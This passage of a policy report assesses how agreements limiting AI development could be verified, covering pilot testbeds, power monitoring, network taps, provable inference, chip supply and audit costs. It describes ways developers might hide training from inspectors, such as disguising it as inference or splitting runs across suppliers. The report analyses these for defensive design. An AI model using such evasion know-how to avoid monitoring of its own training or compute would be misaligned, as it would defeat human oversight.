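
Only Brundage and colleagues give calendar dates, and early 2027 is now weeks away. METR's placement at Anthropic is probably the closest anyone has come to AAL-3, but that level requires broader access. Routine AAL-3 audits do not seem possible by early 2027, though a first trial during the year does. The kind of equipment AAL-4 needs is still being tested on a handful of servers, so that level does not look achievable by late 2027.

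The Oxford report gives more specific estimates than a "few years". It concludes that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that this would be possible after five years of serious effort. Its rating after five years is only "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and "limited" for rules on AI-enabled weapons.

AI may shorten some of this work, since it now writes most of the code at leading developers. It will do less to speed up manufacturing, installation or negotiations. Faster AI research also leaves less time before the checks are needed, so AI may not bring verification any closer to being ready in time.

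### What the pilots have shown

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what is probably the most useful pilot. The startup is fitting checks to two servers, with 16 NVIDIA H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute that uses the servers for real work. The system has to support claims about where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded.

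The institute also controls the attacks on the system and writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid. The results will be published even if the system fails. The attackers will try to fake power readings, forge attestations, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the equipment. The project lasts 18 months, so if it began in the summer of 2026, it will end around early 2028.

Lucid aims to estimate the computing done from power readings with an error of at most 10%. That would be good for a pilot but not enough for a large site. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error equals the output of 10,000 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Lucid accepts that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and calls it "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

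Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a different pilot, which Amodo is building in Sheffield on one rack of NVIDIA's newer H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with a method for re-running a model's work. Amodo's review of progress, which Lucid cites, found that the algorithms for re-running work had advanced significantly. But it rated the security of the checking servers, the installation of taps and physical security as not on track. It also found that nobody had started attacking a system for re-running work to find its weaknesses.

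Power monitoring has produced the most encouraging measurements. In ordinary large-scale training, chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can pick up this pattern and so reveal training hidden in work declared as inference. The best attack the researchers found was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

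The secret run in the earlier example used about 13% of a developer's 50,000 chips for three months. Disguising it this way would take about 25%, which inspectors would notice more easily. A run that lasts weeks would also give the meter many more days of readings, although an attack that works one day may well work the next. Other evidence comes from very little hardware, such as the single H200 measured in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026).

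Cryptographic proofs have also moved from theory to usable software. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that FlashProve, the company's system for proving which model gave an answer, could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that anyone can now use the code, so outsiders can look for flaws in it, though proofs remain expensive.

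None of these pilots has shown that checks on inference would stop a determined developer from training. Reinforcement learning is largely running a model and scoring the results, so a developer could do much of it on servers declared as serving customers and calculate the updates at a hidden site. According to an analysis on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, slowing training substantially would require accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the servers' memory every few minutes, or cutting hidden messages to below 0.01% of the output.

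Wiping memory that often looks difficult. The verifier would fill a machine's memory with random data and then check the contents, to show that there was no room left for a secret model. Cankaya, who designed the system of taps and sealed checking facilities, estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of chips, and hours for their solid-state drives. Hidden messages may be a better target. Cankaya has built a proof-of-concept emulator that isn't yet efficient but reproduces a chip's rounding exactly on other hardware, which would make it hard for a cheater to blame small differences on arithmetic.

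### Retrofitting or waiting for new chips

Retrofitted equipment could cover chips that developers already own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites tamper-detecting power meters and devices that monitor the connections between chips. Unlike an interlock on the chip's data path, these devices can't directly confirm what a chip is computing.

Cost is a good reason to start with retrofits. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the data centre's cost, and that optical taps inside it would add about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million for the outer taps and $20 million to $150 million for the inner ones. Cankaya's target for a whole verification system is under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1%. The taps alone could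 use up most of that 1%, and the checking facility and its guards would cost extra.

Retrofitting isn't always quick, though. Cankaya wants a system deployable in weeks or months, and simple optical splitters are already on sale. But servers in the same rack often use copper cables, which a passive splitter can't tap. The verifier would need either a modified switch or a device that copies the signal and sends it on, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin. An early system would probably monitor the outer connections well but miss much of the work inside each rack.

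New chips would take longer. IFP's three-year timeline ends with a prototype that works in a realistic setting, and manufacturers would then have to finish the design, adopt it and sell it. IFP doubts that companies would do the early work unaided, because none has the necessary mix of skills, resources and incentives. It also warns that developers will install much of the world's future AI hardware during the next few years, before the new chips exist.

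Suppose every chip made from 2030 on included the checks, and the world's computing power doubled each year. After three years, the older chips would supply only an eighth of the total, but there would still be millions of them. If one in a thousand of today's roughly 20 million leading chips went unmonitored, that would be about 20,000 chips, six times as many as a developer would need to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

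So waiting for new chips doesn't avoid the need to retrofit or track the old ones. Retrofits are the better first investment, with new chips as a later replacement if rivals can agree to trust them.

### How far control of the chip supply reaches

The case for checking computing power rests partly on how few companies are involved. One manufacturer, TSMC, dominates the supply of advanced AI chips, and only a few developers have enough of them to train a leading model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that uses this concentration. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before giving the developer access. At first, the rule would apply only to large training runs, to avoid burdening small firms.

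This would work best for developers that rent their chips. When a company trains on its own chips, it is both supplier and developer, so there is no second check unless inspectors or hardware provide one. Even if few companies make the chips, many may own them. TSMC could help officials track future chips as they leave the factory, but it can't tell them what current owners are doing. A country that expects other countries to use its suppliers against it also has a reason to make its own chips.

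Developers could also get around the rules by renting chips abroad. The UN brief warns that this could defeat checks that depend on tracking shipments or locating chips, because the chips may be where their owner said they would be while a foreign customer uses them. Suppliers can ask who their customers are, much as banks do, but only if their own governments require it. They would also have to pool their reports, because a developer could divide a run of 10²⁶ operations among 32 suppliers, using about 1,000 chips from each for 90 days, and each supplier would see a job of only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

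The Oxford report cautiously assumes that developers will be able to train across many sites with little loss of efficiency, and that any rules must therefore cover small data centres too. This assumption is sensible for a treaty meant to last a decade, but it removes much of the advantage of having only a few sites to monitor.

More efficient training causes a similar problem without anyone trying to cheat. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that now takes 90 days to train on 32,000 H100s could be trained in the same time on 4,000 three years later. The site would use about 4 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which one satellite study found every data centre. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but more firms would then exceed it and the verifier would have more sites to equip. A fixed limit would keep the work manageable but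 cover less of the danger each year.

Openly released models are the hardest case, because the large-scale training is already done. Further training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10²⁰ operations, which one server with eight H100s could do in about three days. No plausible system for monitoring computing power would cover every such server. An audit before release could still help, as could checks on dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesisers, but nobody can recall a model once it has been released.

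Chip supply is therefore a good way to reach frontier developers for the next few years. It gives much less control over people who reproduce their results later or who start from a model someone else has released.

### Who could make developers accept checks

The Illinois law and the White House pledges both call for human auditors. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes proposals from other states, Congress, the executive branch and industry that would extend outside assessment. The organisation cautions that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still "notoriously difficult". Legislators have even less reason to require network taps, which nobody has tried at scale. But they could prepare for taps cheaply by requiring new data centres to leave space for a checking facility and to use connections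 that inspectors could tap later.

On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, Milton reports. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, because a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Fortune also described American AI policy as chaotic and changing rapidly. Public support from employees makes it harder for their employers to resist checks, but it doesn't pay for equipment or oblige anyone to install it.

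Governments can also influence developers as customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of government AI purchases, with stricter conditions for health and defence. In many cases this could be done without a new law, and a developer might then use the same audit to reassure private customers. The condition wouldn't affect a developer that gives its model away or doesn't want government contracts.

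Insurance could bring audits to more developers. Insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. If ordinary policies clearly excluded such losses, a developer would have to buy separate cover, and the insurer could insist on an audit first. Insurance works less well for a disaster so large that neither the developer nor its insurer could cover the damage, because companies have less reason to prevent losses they would not have to pay for.

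Ordinary customers may pay for some of the technology. IFP compares it to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove a car's mileage. A hospital might likewise pay extra for proof that it is getting the model it chose. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* presents such commercial uses as a way to prepare supply chains before governments need the equipment in large numbers. This seems right for checks on inference. But the hospital has no particular reason to care whether the developer is secretly training another model elsewhere, so the market is unlikely to pay for checks that a developer's disclosures are complete.

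Agreements between states would have to cover that gap, and diplomacy has made a little progress. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. Military AI is also one of the hardest subjects to verify, and the Oxford report expects checks on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

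Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the US and China cooperate on more cross-border risks. Governments can practise verification before there is a treaty. Milton points out that Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing secrets. He suggests holding similar mock inspections in British data centres.

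### What a small developer would pay

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 AI chips that cost $30,000 each, or $30 million in total, and makes four important changes to its models each year. These are rough estimates, based partly on figures from much larger or smaller systems.

| Check | Cost to this developer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human audits | About $430,000 a year | Three auditors for four weeks per change, at AVERI's average cost |
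| AI auditors | Perhaps $40,000 a year, plus people to check the findings | The $10,000 limit per test in O'Keefe and Frazier's example law |
| Attestation | Up to $2.1 million of lost capacity | A slowdown of up to 7%, on chips that already have the feature |
| Network taps | Cheap outer taps, but three extra racks beside the existing 31 | The smallest checking facility Cankaya describes, and 32 chips per rack |
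| Guarantee processors | Up to $30 million | Replacing every chip, if the old ones can't take the device |
| Re-running 300 of a million training steps | 0.03% more computing, plus a machine both sides trust | The sampling example given earlier |
| Proofs for 1% of answers | 70% to 95% more computing for inference | The 70- to 95-fold overhead Pogorelec reports |
| A design with a proven guard | Fairly little, if an approved guard exists | Other firms share the cost of the proof; nobody has one for a general chatbot |

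Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. The three extra racks would add about 10% to this developer's equipment, but only 0.1% at a site with 100,000 chips. Guards and inspectors would widen the gap.

The developer could avoid most of the hardware cost by renting from a company that already has the checks and can spread the expense across its customers. This may be the cheapest way to cover small firms if the supplier is in a country with rules, but it is a loophole if the country has none. Exempting small firms would be even cheaper, and is reasonable as long as they can't train anything very dangerous. That assumption becomes less safe each year as training gets cheaper.

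### Results that would change the estimates

Lucid's attack results will probably be the most informative evidence on timing. If skilled attackers fail to fake the readings or smuggle out data, a larger trial would be worth funding immediately. If they succeed by exploiting ordinary software bugs, engineers can fix the bugs and try again. A cheap physical attack that defeated several layers together would be much worse, because it would support some experts' view that rival states can never rely on this equipment.

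The next useful trial would involve several thousand chips doing real training and inference, with both copper and optical connections. One team would hide training in the declared work while another tried to find it. Milton wants the UK's AI Security Institute to try hiding training this way in Amodo's pilot, which would be a good start. If the checks accounted for more than 95% of the computing, with few false alarms and no serious slowdown, the Oxford report's estimate of a few years would look realistic. If the error stayed near 10%, large sites would still need inspectors to explain the difference.

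Whether the checks can reach every developer depends most on how quickly the compute needed to match a leading model falls. If it halved each year, governments would have some time to extend checks from the largest data centres to smaller ones. If it fell tenfold each year, a model that needed 32,000 chips this year would need only 320 two years later, and a verifier who had spent those years equipping the largest sites would have no checks at the smaller ones where such a model could then be trained.
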